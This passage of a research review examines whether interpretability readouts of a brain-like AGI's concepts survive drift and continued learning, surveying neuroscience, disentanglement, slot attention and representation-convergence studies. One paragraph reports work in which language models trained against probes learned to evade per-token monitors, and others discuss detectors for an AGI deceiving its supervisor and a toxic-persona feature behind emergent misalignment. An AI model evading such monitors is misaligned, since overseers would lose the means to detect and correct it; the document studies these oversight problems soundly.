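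The brain may do something comparable in a simple case. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* describes a part of the brainstem that keeps maps of sights, sounds and eye movements aligned, even when an animal wears prism glasses that shift what it sees. Byrnes guesses that the mechanism might need as few as eight adjustable parameters, because the maps move without changing shape.

Drift seems to preserve the shape of a code in some cases but not others. Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, followed more than 110,000 neurons in four cortical regions for 47 days while mice ran through a figure-of-eight maze. Their results were about as favourable to realignment as possible: the drift was consistent with a rotation or reflection, both of which preserve distances, and fluctuations in its speed were correlated between regions.

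The piriform recordings are much less favourable. The similarities between responses to very different smells changed over time, until they resembled the original ones little more than they would have if the smells' labels had been shuffled. The difference may arise because the mouse meets the maze's shape again on every run, and the code in Peters and colleagues' recordings mirrored that shape, while nothing comparable links a set of unrelated smells. An AGI's world model would presumably contain both kinds of concept.

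Juan Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, showed that aligning neural activity between days can keep a decoder accurate for up to two years when the behaviour stays the same. They recorded from motor, premotor and somatosensory areas in monkeys performing a reaching task. The set of neurons they could record kept changing, and decoders tied to particular neurons deteriorated. They instead reduced each day's activity to a few shared patterns that describe how the neurons vary together, and aligned these patterns between days. The aligned patterns followed very similar courses through time.

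The monkeys made the same few reaches throughout, which provided good anchors. Some of the change in the recordings occurred because the electrodes sampled different neurons from one day to the next, so the result doesn't show that individual neurons changed as much as the recordings did. It does show that a population of neurons can have a stable code even when a researcher can't rely on any single neuron. An AGI would change more over two years of learning than a monkey would over two years of reaching for the same targets.

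Realignment fails if the concept itself has changed. In the two-neuron system, suppose the patterns for cake and rain stay the same, but the AGI revises its understanding of debt and its pattern moves to (0.8, −0.6). Because the anchors haven't moved, the engineers leave the detector unchanged, and it gives debt a reading of 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. More anchors would help only if some were close enough to debt to have moved with it.

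A concept may also split. An AGI that starts with a rough idea of deceiving its supervisor might come to distinguish an outright lie, a true statement chosen to mislead, and a convenient silence. Even if engineers could locate all three patterns, they would still have to decide which of them the old detector was supposed to catch. They couldn't settle this from the geometry of the patterns, because it depends on what people meant.

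### Artificial networks that go on training

Developers often train a language model further after researchers have built tools to interpret it, so there is some evidence about how well such tools keep working. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Connor Kissane and colleagues (2024) found that sparse autoencoders trained on base models usually worked on versions of those models trained further for conversation.

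Directions for character traits can also remain informative after further training. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, found directions in a model's activity for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They then trained the model on data that strengthened or weakened those traits. How far its activity moved along the original direction closely matched how much its behaviour changed.

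Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) similarly used a sparse autoencoder in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They compared a model's activity before and after training on narrowly harmful examples that made it misbehave more widely. A feature associated with a toxic persona had become more active, and the team could increase or reduce the misbehaviour by changing that feature's activity.

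These results are encouraging, but further training of this kind is a mild test. It is brief compared with the original training, and the network probably already has most of the concepts it needs. A brain-like AGI that worked as a chemist for a year would have to form concepts it did not have when its developers fitted their interpretability tools.

Training can also teach a model to evade a monitor. Rohan Gupta and Erik Jenner (2025), in *RL-Obfuscation*, rewarded language models for avoiding detection by probes. The models learned to evade probes that judged each token (a word or part of a word) separately, but monitors that considered the whole response were harder to evade. Ordinary drift moves a pattern away from a probe by accident, whereas this training rewarded evasion. Developers could unintentionally put an AGI under the same pressure if they penalised it whenever a detector went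 off.

Systems that keep learning after release can suffer catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases old abilities. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) taught language models new facts and then retested them on older questions. Scores on those questions fell by 89% when training could change every weight, by 71% with a common method that trains a small add-on, and by only 11% when training changed just the memory slots most specific to the new facts. Lin and colleagues measured knowledge and did not test whether probes kept working, but a probe would probably last longer in a network that changes in few places. Engineers would also know where to look if they kept a record of the altered slots.

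Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had a model write its own training examples and update its weights with them. It still tended to forget earlier updates as later ones accumulated. Because the examples are text, an inspector can read what each update was meant to teach the model, but the text doesn't show how the update affected the rest of the network.

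### Frozen Thought Assessors

Byrnes has suggested that programmers could train an AGI's Thought Assessors on labelled videos and then freeze them before releasing the AGI. One Assessor might respond to thoughts about human flourishing, and the AGI would receive reward according to how strongly its thoughts activated that Assessor. He worries that as the AGI learned more, its world model would gradually change until the frozen Assessor responded to something else.

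The two-neuron example shows how this could happen without any fault in the Assessor. Suppose the debt detector had been an Assessor that rewarded thoughts of helping people out of debt. After the code drifted, it would stop rewarding those thoughts and reward thoughts of cake instead. The AGI would still know what debt was and could explain it correctly, but it would no longer have a reason to do anything about it.

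An Assessor's errors are more dangerous than a detector's because the AGI acts on the Assessor's scores. If drift makes the Assessor give 0.35 to real human flourishing and 0.8 to some unrelated thought, the AGI's planning will settle on the unrelated thought, even if it is one in a million. Average accuracy over ordinary thoughts is a poor measure of this risk because planning selects the highest-scoring thought.

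In Byrnes's account of the brain, the Thought Assessors never stop learning. Each time someone eats cake, the sweet taste corrects the relevant Assessor, however much the cortex has changed since the last slice. The Assessor for human flourishing has no comparable sensory signal to correct it. Freezing it removes the need for such a signal, but also stops the learning that keeps the brain's Assessors attached to the right concepts.

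Freezing the decoder could influence how the code develops. In *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control* (2009), subjects controlled a device through a fixed decoder that read a fixed group of neurons. The relationship between the neurons and the device was unstable at first, then stabilized. The brain had adapted to the decoder, whereas engineers usually try to fit the decoder to the brain.

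An AGI's world model might likewise settle around a frozen Assessor if the Assessor's output affected what the model learned. But a subject controlling a device can see whether it goes where it should. If a frozen Assessor were the only check, learning could stabilise whatever pattern produced a high score, whether or not that pattern still had anything to do with people flourishing.

### Keeping a readout up to date

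The simplest remedy is to refit the readouts periodically. In the example with a 10% daily loss, engineers who wanted to keep the overlap above 80% would have to refit them every two days. At the rate of loss estimated from the piriform recordings, they could wait about six days. If an AGI learned a hundred times faster than an animal, that six-day wait would shrink to less than an hour and a half.

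Developers could save a copy of the AGI at each fitting and later run the old and new versions on the same million inputs, which would give them as many anchors as they wanted. This should make rotations and other regular changes fairly easy to correct. People would still have to label any concepts that the old version lacked.

A fixed inspection schedule also relies on change being gradual. *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* (Micou and O'Leary, 2026) reports that drift measured in the parietal and visual cortex does not behave like an accumulation of small, normally distributed steps. An AGI that suddenly understood something new might act on it well before the next inspection.

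Readouts could instead learn alongside the model. Micou and O'Leary show that abrupt jumps can make this easier if they affect only a few cells at a time. If ten neurons change a lot while the other 990 remain consistent with one another, a readout can detect the ten that changed and give them new weights. The changes would be harder to identify if all 1,000 neurons had shifted slightly.

Such a readout can drift because it uses its own earlier judgements as a guide. If each update preserved 99% of the remaining original meaning, only about 5% would be left after 300 updates (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The readout would still appear to work, because its judgements would always agree with its recent ones. Fresh labels from people would prevent this drift, but only for cases people can judge correctly.

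The remaining option is an alarm that goes off when the AGI's activity no longer resembles the activity engineers used to fit the readout. They could keep some anchors out of the realignment and check whether the corrected readout still worked on them. Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a simple algorithm could detect when an AGI's thoughts had moved outside the range where its learned concepts and preferences could be trusted. He expects that finding out what the AGI was thinking at that point would be much harder. One of his ideas is to shut the AGI down at each alarm so that programmers can examine the thought and score it by hand, but he doubts they could keep up.

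An alarm can also miss a change, as in the case where debt moved but both anchors stayed where they were. The more common problem would probably be that it goes off too often, because forming new concepts is part of the AGI's purpose. Developers could have each alarm block the thought that triggered it, but Byrnes points out that if the AGI were then too cautious to do anything, they would be tempted to reduce its caution until it became useful. They would then be setting the alarm's threshold by how much work the AGI got done.

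## Experiments on disentangled and object-centric learning

An AGI's concept of cake would be much easier to interpret if the AGI stored each property of a cake in a separate latent variable. Unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee this, but some training methods might make it more likely in practice. Researchers have tested such methods for about a decade, mostly on small images of simple objects.

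### How a β-VAE learns

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks. The encoder compresses a picture into a few latents, often ten, and the decoder tries to redraw the picture from them. For each latent, the encoder produces a mean and a standard deviation. The decoder receives a random value drawn from that range, so it has to work with noisy information. In a β-VAE, training reduces the sum of two terms:

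loss = reconstruction error + β × information cost

The information penalty measures how far the encoder's output for each picture departs from a standard Gaussian. A latent whose mean is always 0 and standard deviation always 1 has a penalty of zero, but it is pure noise. A latent with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives the decoder a lot of information, and its penalty averages about 2.3 units if its values have a variance of 1 across all pictures. An ordinary VAE has a β of 1. According to *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018), higher values often separate the factors better but make the reconstructions worse.

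Penalizing the information in the latents can push a model to separate properties that need different precision. Suppose pictures show a cake whose position and shade of icing vary independently, each with a variance of 1. An error in position spoils many pixels, so the decoder needs position to within 0.1, but it needs shade only to within 0.5. If each property has its own latent, the two latents carry 2.3 + 0.7 = 3.0 nats of information. If each latent is an equal mixture of the two properties, noise in either latent affects both properties, so both latents have to be precise to within 0.1 and the total rises to 4.6 nats.

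If position and shade needed the same precision, the mixture would give no higher a loss than the separate latents, so training would favor neither. Work by Michal Rolínek, Dominik Zietlow and colleagues in 2019 and 2021 supports this by showing that ordinary VAEs separate factors only when the data have a helpful bias.

### How researchers score the result

Scoring a model requires pictures whose true factors are known. One popular set, Shapes3D, has 480,000 pictures of an object in a room, one for each combination of six factors: the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size, shape and orientation.

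The mutual information gap, a common score, measures how much information each latent carries about a factor and subtracts the second-highest amount from the highest. The gap is 0.8 if one latent carries 90% of the information about wall colour and the next carries 10%, and zero if two latents carry half each. Other scores check whether each latent responds to only one factor. Two latents that both track only wall colour would score low on the gap but high on these other measures.

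An inspector should care more about scores that test whether each latent encodes only one factor. A duplicate latent wastes some of the inspector's time, but a latent that mixes wall colour with size has no simple name. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) also favours these scores when a model may have more latents than there are factors. The choice of score can affect which model looks best, since *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that the scores do not always agree.

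### The experiment with 12,000 models

By 2018, several variants of the β-VAE had good published results. Locatello and colleagues compared six of them, using six penalty strengths, seven image datasets and 50 random seeds, a total of 12,600 combinations. The seed determines the network's initial weights and other random choices in training.

On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. Because of the seed, runs with poor settings often scored higher than runs with good ones.

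None of the label-free measures the team tried, including reconstruction error, dependably identified a lucky run. They also tested whether good settings carry over from one set of pictures to another. When they chose settings by one score on one set and reused them on the same set with a new seed, the result matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time. On a different set of pictures, this fell to 59.3%, not much better than chance. A developer who found good settings on labelled toy data would therefore have learned little about how to train an AGI on unlabelled experience.

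One partial remedy is to train the same design from many seeds and compare the results. Models that separate the factors should resemble one another more than models that mix them, because factors can be mixed in many different ways. Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking uses this idea to score models without labels, but few developers could afford to train an AGI dozens of times to find the version that is easiest to interpret.

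The experiment used an earlier generation of methods, and scores have since improved. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports a method that found all six factors in Shapes3D. It beat the next-best method by 16% to 21% on a standard score, on that dataset and one other. The test conditions have changed less. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) still uses Shapes3D and similar toy datasets, and *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) follows the 2019 procedure, with ten seeds, six values of β and labels used only for scoring.

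Even in these toy datasets, someone had to decide what counts as a factor. Cars3D has three factors: the camera's elevation, its horizontal angle, and which of 183 cars is in the picture. A person would describe a car by its length, colour and number of doors, but a model that gave each of these its own latent would get no credit for separating them.

### How slot attention works

A β-VAE describes the whole picture with one fixed set of latents. If one of them stands for the colour of the cake, there is nowhere obvious to put the colour of a second cake. Object-centric methods deal with this by giving each object its own group of latents, called a slot. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced the method that most later work builds on:

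1. An image network turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, each of which describes a small region and its position.
2. The slots, seven for example, start as random draws from one shared distribution.
3. Each slot receives a matching score for each region. A formula converts these scores into shares, so that the slots' shares of any one region add up to 1.
4. Each slot averages the features of all the regions, weighted by its shares, and a small recurrent network uses this average to update the slot.
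5. The matching and updating happen three times.
6. A decoder draws each slot separately, along with a mask for where the drawing belongs, and the masks combine the drawings into one scene.

Training adjusts the networks until the combined scene resembles the original picture.

The slots compete because their shares of each region must add up to 1. Suppose a region that shows cake has a matching score of 2 with slot A and 0 with slot B. Their shares are then e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88 and 0.12. Slot A therefore takes in more of the cake's features, which might raise its score to 4 and its share to 0.98 in the next round. Slot B is left with regions that slot A matches poorly, such as the table.

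All the slots use the same weights, so they share one format. An inspector could train a single probe for colour and use it on every slot. Ruthenis hoped to do much the same with a whole world model, but here the designers built in the shared format. The inspector would still have to check which slot held the cake, because that varies from run to run.

### From coloured blocks to real video

The usual measure of performance, the adjusted Rand index, compares the model's grouping of pixels with the true grouping. A perfect match scores 100 and a random grouping scores about 0. Slot attention scored 98.8 on computer-drawn scenes with up to six simple solids, and 91.3 on flat coloured shapes. When the team replaced the attention step with an ordinary network, both scores fell to about 60.

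These figures leave out background pixels, which can hide serious errors. *Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026) describes a model that splits the background into many pieces and still scores 0.958 out of 1 on the foreground, but only 0.310 with the background included. Many papers therefore also report mean best overlap, which takes the slot mask that best fits each true object and divides the area they share by the total area they cover. *TSA* (2026) notes that this measure is more sensitive to exact boundaries.

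Photographs are much harder to separate into objects than pictures of coloured blocks because of their textures, shadows and clutter. A method called DINOSAUR made progress by changing the reconstruction target. *QASA* (2026) explains that DINOSAUR's slots reconstruct the features that an already trained vision network extracts from the picture, instead of the pixels. That network has learned without labels to give similar features to similar things, so part of the work of finding objects is done before the slots are applied.

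Video adds another clue, since the parts of an object tend to move together. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes two extensions of slot attention that use such clues, one predicting motion and the other depth. The table gives results on YouTube-VIS, a collection of real videos, from *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* (2026), which proposes the SlotCurri method.

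| Method | Main idea | Foreground grouping | Mean best overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEVE | Slots for video | 15.0 | 19.1 |
| VideoSAUR | Pretrained features | 28.9 | 26.3 |
| SlotContrast | Consistency over time | 38.0 | 33.7 |
| SlotCurri | Adding slots during training | 44.8 | 35.5 |

The drop from 98.8 to 44.8 overstates the difference between blocks and real scenes, because the video score covers up to 76 frames and a slot loses points if it switches from one dog to another. But an overlap of 35.5 is still low. On average, an object and its best-fitting slot share only about a third of their combined area. More data may not be enough to fix this. *Zero-Shot Object-Centric Representation Learning* (2024) found that slot models with pretrained encoders worked on new kinds of pictures but did not improve with larger training sets at the model sizes tested. *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric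 Learning* (2026) still uses YouTube-VIS as a benchmark.

### Whether segmentation models have made slots unnecessary

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that the field has been working on a problem that other tools have largely solved. Segmentation models can outline the objects in a picture, and an ordinary network can then encode each object separately.

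"Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?" compared slot methods with two segmentation models on computer-generated scenes of scanned household objects. In scenes with 11 to 23 objects, the best slot method had a mean best overlap of 29.9, against 63.8 for a segmentation model called HQES and 69.7 for Segment Anything. Neither segmentation model had trained on these scenes. HQES masks were also more useful on a test in which misleading backgrounds confuse classifiers, where accuracy was 78.5% with them and 71.5% with masks from the slot method. Choosing the right mask among many remains difficult, and one of the paper's selection rules used the correct answer, which would not be available in practice.

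This is a strong reason to use segmentation models to find objects, but a weaker reason to stop studying slots in a world model. Segmentation models learn from pictures with objects already outlined (151,000 for HQES and 11 million for Segment Anything), so they reproduce the division into objects used in those examples. Applied to an AGI's camera feed, such a model would outline the cake, but it wouldn't show whether the AGI represented the cake separately from the plate. Its outlines could still provide labels for a probe to detect such a representation.

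Rubinstein and colleagues have good reason to complain that researchers working on slot-based models have concentrated on finding the outlines of objects. They found little evidence for the larger benefits often claimed for object-centric learning, such as needing fewer examples or identifying causes.

### Face cells in macaques

If the brain separates factors, a brain-like AGI might do so too without being designed to. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) looked for signs of such separation in earlier recordings of 159 face-selective neurons from two macaques. The neurons were in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, and were recorded while the monkeys viewed 2,100 photographs of human faces. Higgins and colleagues trained β-VAEs on mirror images of the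 same faces.

They then predicted each neuron's activity from a model's latents and measured how much the prediction relied on a single latent. The β-VAE scored higher than every alternative they tried, including an ordinary VAE, a face-recognition network and a largely handcrafted model of faces. One neuron followed a latent for gender and another a latent for smiling. Across 400 β-VAEs, those that separated the factors better also matched single neurons better, with a correlation of 0.96.

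Another test bears directly on the choice between sweetness and richness and their rotated versions. The team created artificial neurons from randomly weighted combinations of the recorded ones, and these matched single latents far less well. So the match depended on the particular axes the real neurons used, not just on the information they collectively carried.

The latents were harder to name than these examples suggest. When 300 people chose from 17 possible answers for each of 11 latents, an average of 32.1% agreed on the most popular label, compared with the 11.8% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 10.9% to 70.5% across the latents.

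The β-VAE also captured only part of what the neurons represent. A single latent explained more than half as much activity as all 50 dimensions of the handcrafted model in only about 10% of the neurons. The photographs were grey, frontal views of mostly expressionless faces, and the team analysed only strongly face-selective neurons. Faces may be an unusually favourable case because they all have the same parts in the same places.

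*Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles* (Soulos and Isik, 2024) extended the approach to people. Raters could interpret most of the model's latents, and the latents also predicted brain-scan responses to faces well. But each point in a brain scan averages over a huge number of neurons, so scans cannot show whether single human neurons separate the factors too.

### Why neurons might separate factors

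*Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation based on the facts that neurons cannot fire at a negative rate and that firing uses energy.

Suppose again that sweetness and richness vary evenly and independently between −1 and 1. A neuron that follows sweetness needs a baseline of 1 to stay at or above zero. Its energy use, taken as its average squared activity, is its variance plus the square of its baseline, or 1/3 + 1 = 4/3. A second neuron for richness brings the total to 8/3, or about 2.67. The rotated quantities u and v can fall to about −1.41, so their neurons need a baseline of 1.41. Each uses 1/3 + 2 = 7/3, for a total of about 4.67. Both pairs carry the same information, but the pair that represents sweetness and richness separately uses much less energy.

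Whittington and colleagues proved that the code that uses the least energy separates the factors in this way, and extended the result to neurons that receive only mixtures of the factors. Jacob Zavatone-Veth later found an error in the published version of this extension. The extension holds only if each neuron's activity is a linear function of the factors.

The correction matters because neurons can avoid using energy on a baseline. Suppose one neuron fires in proportion to u when u is positive and is otherwise silent, a second does the same when u is negative, and two more do this for v. This mixed code uses half the energy of the best linear code with equally strong outgoing connections. Four neurons that encoded sweetness and richness in the same way would use the same amount of energy, so minimising energy would no longer favour either pair and the original ambiguity would return.

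The evidence for nonlinear networks is therefore experimental. On Shapes3D, networks with these constraints often separated the factors better than methods designed to do so. In deeper networks trained on nonlinear data, only the later layers separated them, so an inspector might have to find the right layer first.

*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024), from the same research group, specifies more exactly when separate neurons use less energy than a mixed one. Suppose a mixed neuron follows sweetness plus richness. If some cake has the lowest possible value of both, the neuron needs a baseline of 2, which adds 2² = 4 to its energy use. Two separate neurons need baselines of 1 each, which add 1² + 1² = 2. If no such cake exists and the sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron needs a baseline of only 1.2,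 which adds 1.2² = 1.44. Mixing then uses less energy, provided that sweetness and richness stay uncorrelated.

Separation of the factors therefore depends mostly on whether their extreme values occur together. In one test, removing a single data point changed the best code from one that separated the factors to one that mixed them. In nonlinear networks, too, removing extreme combinations mixed the factors much more than adding correlations that left those combinations in place.

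This may explain why grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around, shift their firing places towards rewards in some experiments but not in others. Whittington and colleagues reproduced the shift in a network when objects always stayed in the same places, but not when the objects moved between tasks.

Many combinations of features would be missing from an AGI's experience. For example, hardly anyone has enormous debts without ever having had income or property, because nobody would lend to such a person. If the AGI's units encoded information as efficiently as the units in these networks, some of them might represent a mixture of debt and wealth, even if the AGI could reason well about each.

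### Concepts without pixels

None of these experiments tested a concept like debt or honesty. A slot attends to regions of a picture, and a debt does not occupy a region. Given a photograph of a baker and a customer who owes her money, slot attention might assign each person a slot, but it would have no designated place to represent the debt.

A β-VAE would probably not represent the debt, because training keeps information only if it improves the reconstructed image enough to outweigh the penalty for encoding it. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) describes β-VAEs with a β of 4 that failed to represent the rotation of a cube. One drew a cylinder instead, with the right colour and location. A debt might change a few digits on a bank statement, which would alter the image far less than rotating a cube does. Representing debts would be much more useful to a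 model trained to predict what people would do over several years, but these benchmarks don't include that task.

Even if such a model represented debt, researchers could not score it in the usual way, because there is no agreed list of the factors that make up a debt. A lawyer might divide a debt into the amount, the creditor, the due date and the security, while the debtor might think mainly about shame. Locatello and colleagues noted in 2019 that the true factors may be hard to identify in data that is harder for people to interpret than images.

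Researchers could avoid part of this problem by using a simulated world whose program recorded every loan and every false statement. They could then test whether a learner represented the size of a debt separately from its due date. The test would be less informative about honesty, because the programmers would first have to decide what counted as a lie.

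## Experiments comparing learned concepts with human ones

People have no agreed list of the factors that make up the concept of debt, but they can say whether a debt is more like a promise or a theft. Researchers can therefore compare a network with people by checking which concepts each treats as similar, without first listing the factors.

### Comparing similarities

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares learned concepts with human ones. Researchers measure how different each pair of items is within each system, then check whether the two systems rank the pairs in the same order. Suppose the items are a cake, a loaf of bread and a brick. A person rates the difference between each pair from 0 to 10. For each network, the difference is the distance between the patterns of activity that the two items produce.

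| Pair | Person | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake and bread | 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Bread and brick | 7 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Cake and brick | 9 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Network A puts the pairs in the same order as the person, so the rank correlation between them is 1. Network B treats bread as most like a brick, perhaps because both are brown and oblong, and its correlation with the person is 0.5. A network that ordered three pairs at random would get a perfect score one time in six, so real studies need many more items; a hundred items give 4,950 pairs.

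The method is convenient because it doesn't require matching one system's neurons to the other's, but for the same reason it can't show which axes a system uses. Rotation preserves distances, so a network that stored cakes as u and v would score 1 against one that stored them as sweetness and richness. The study of face cells in macaques could distinguish such axes because it matched single neurons to single latents. A high similarity score shows only that two systems arrange things alike, so an inspector would still have to find the direction that represents sweetness.

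### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's view that what people perceive is a shadow of an ideal reality. If the hypothesis is right, and human brains approach the same model, an AGI would share many human concepts because both had learned them from the same world. The natural abstraction hypothesis makes a similar prediction.

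Their main measure counts shared neighbours. For each item in a set, they find the ten other items that one network represents most similarly to it, do the same for a second network, and calculate the overlap. If three of the ten are the same, the score is 0.3. To compare a vision model with a language model, they use pictures and their captions.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that models that solved more tasks were more like one another. Language models that were better at predicting text also tended to match vision models better. However, the overlap between language and vision reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten, compared with 0.01 expected by chance with about a thousand pictures. They leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

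Huh and colleagues explain the convergence partly by the number of tasks a network has to do. Many representations are good enough for one task, but each additional task rules some of them out. Larger networks are also more likely to be able to form the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions. This reasoning should apply to an AGI, though they don't expect it to hold for systems built for a single purpose.

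They also prove convergence in an idealised case. If a network learns which observations occur close together in time, the similarity it learns between two things can depend on how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. Suppose cake is in view 1% of the time, candles 1%, and both together 0.5%. They occur together 0.005 / (0.01 × 0.01) = 50 times as often as they would by chance, and their similarity is the logarithm of 50, about 3.9, plus a constant. A second network with different senses would learn the same similarity if its senses recorded the same events.

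A test with colours supports this. Huh and colleagues derived one set of colour similarities from how colours occur together in images, and others from language models. All of these sets resembled the way people perceive colours, with similar shades close together.

The proof assumes that each kind of observation captures everything about an event, but Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a picture can't convey a belief in freedom of speech. This limitation matters less for an AGI that has both cameras and text than for a network with only one of them.

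### Re-tests of the hypothesis

Similarity scores can be inflated when networks have many dimensions or many layers. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some measures give high scores to unrelated representations if these have many dimensions and the sample is small. Deeper networks also tend to score higher because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so each added layer gives more chances of a high score by luck.

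To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched their pictures, measured the similarity that remained, and counted only similarity above the level that shuffling could explain. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. With centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall arrangement of all the items, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. With shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place near each other, but not in the distances between them.

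Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best score over all layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so the networks may still be converging in their overall arrangement.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) question the shared neighbours too. The original test used 1,024 pictures with captions. In so small a set, both networks' closest match to a photograph of a car may be some other vehicle, because the set contains nothing closer. In a much larger set, the vision model's closest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make of car. When they searched a set of 15 million items, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models or pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large sets.

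Agreement between vision and language stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the set as neighbours, so the two kinds of network share broad categories. Longer captions increased the agreement, but only up to a length of between 100 and 250 words. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent language models also did not continue the trend that Huh and colleagues found.

If an AGI and its inspectors agreed only this broadly, the inspectors might find the region of the world model that deals with dishonesty but struggle to distinguish lying from staying silent when it is convenient. The result may understate the agreement to expect with an AGI that sees and reads as people do, since networks with the same kind of input agreed much better.

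Some philosophical critics accept the shared structure but doubt the explanation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues for common structure across different kinds of data but calls the Platonic version unmotivated. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similarity alone does not determine what a representation is about. For example, two networks might both group cakes with cake-shaped candles, and a similarity score would not show whether the shared pattern meant "cake" or "cake-shaped". Finding out would require testing how each network uses the pattern, such as whether it uses the pattern to predict that an object is edible.

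### Translation without paired examples

Byrnes's hope of matching two world models by their structure came from software that translates between languages without example translations. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did something similar with text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often 768, that a network produces to represent a piece of text. Two networks give the same sentence completely different lists.

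Jha and colleagues took a million short texts for one network and a million different texts for the other, so their method never saw the same text in both formats. It learned to convert each network's embeddings into a shared format and from there into the other network's format. Training imposed three main requirements:

- A second network, trained to detect translations, should be unable to distinguish a translated embedding from a real one.
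- Translating an embedding to the other format and back should return the original.
- Texts that are close together before translation should stay close together afterwards.

A translation passed the test if it was closer to the correct embedding than to any of the other 8,191 in a batch. For new texts of the same kind, between 82% and 100% of translations passed, depending on the pair of networks. Comparing the untranslated embeddings directly almost never worked for networks built on different underlying models.

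These results show that structure alone can be enough to match two learned spaces. Real text presumably forms an irregular cloud that fits another network's cloud in only one way, unlike the round cloud of cakes in the rotation example.

The method worked less well on unfamiliar material. On medical records, accuracy ranged from 1% to 60% for networks built on different underlying models. For translations to or from CLIP, a network trained partly on images, it ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. The method also needed a lot of data. In one test, accuracy was 81% with 50,000 embeddings from one of the networks but 1% with 10,000.

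Translation gives people labels only if they can already interpret the target. Jha and colleagues could do so because they had the second network and could feed it any phrase. To test whether a translated medical record was about a disease, they embedded the disease's name and measured how close that embedding was to the translated record. They also used existing software to reconstruct text from translated embeddings. For some pairs of networks, a language model judged that the reconstructions revealed information about as many as 80% of a sample of 50 company emails.

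An inspector could try the same approach with an AGI, using a well-understood language model as the target. This would be harder than anything Jha and colleagues attempted, because their networks all learned from human text and were all designed to put texts with similar meanings close together. A world model learned from years of experience might arrange the same information very differently, and concepts missing from the language model would have no match. The method also translates the embedding of a whole text, whereas Byrnes wanted to match individual concepts and the connections between them.

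### Where vision models and people disagree

Networks that agree with one another might still disagree with people. One way to test this is to show people and networks the same three pictures and compare which one they pick as the odd one out. Given a lizard, a dog and a fern, most people would presumably choose the fern, but a network that relied heavily on colour and texture might choose the dog.

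Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, gave people and vision models three versions of this task. When the pictures came from broadly different categories, the models agreed with the majority of people 36% to 57% of the time. Random choices would agree 33% of the time, and people agreed with one another 62% of the time. When all three pictures came from the same category, the models scored 46% to 63%, compared with 66% for people. The models did best when the task was to notice a category boundary, scoring 70% to 94%, compared with 89% for people.

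To retrain the models, the team first adjusted one network to imitate an existing collection of human judgements, then used it to produce a huge number of artificial judgements about other pictures. When they trained the other models on these, agreement on the broad categories rose to between 66% and 69%. The models could exceed the human figure because they were scored on agreement with the majority, whose judgement is more predictable than any one person's.

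Retraining also changed how the models represented pictures. Before retraining, one model represented lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards, it represented them close to other animals. The models also became better at other tasks, such as learning a new category from a single example, where accuracy improved in 32 of 40 tests.

Developers could use a similar method to make an AGI's concepts more like human ones, at least where people can judge similarity, but they would have to check that the effect lasted as the AGI kept learning.

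A network can predict brain activity well and still classify images differently from people. In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that the better a network was at recognising objects, the better it predicted activity in a monkey's visual cortex. Robert Geirhos and colleagues later showed that such networks can make errors very unlike human ones. Given a picture of a cat with the texture of an elephant's skin, people tend to see a cat, but a standard network tends to classify it as an elephant.

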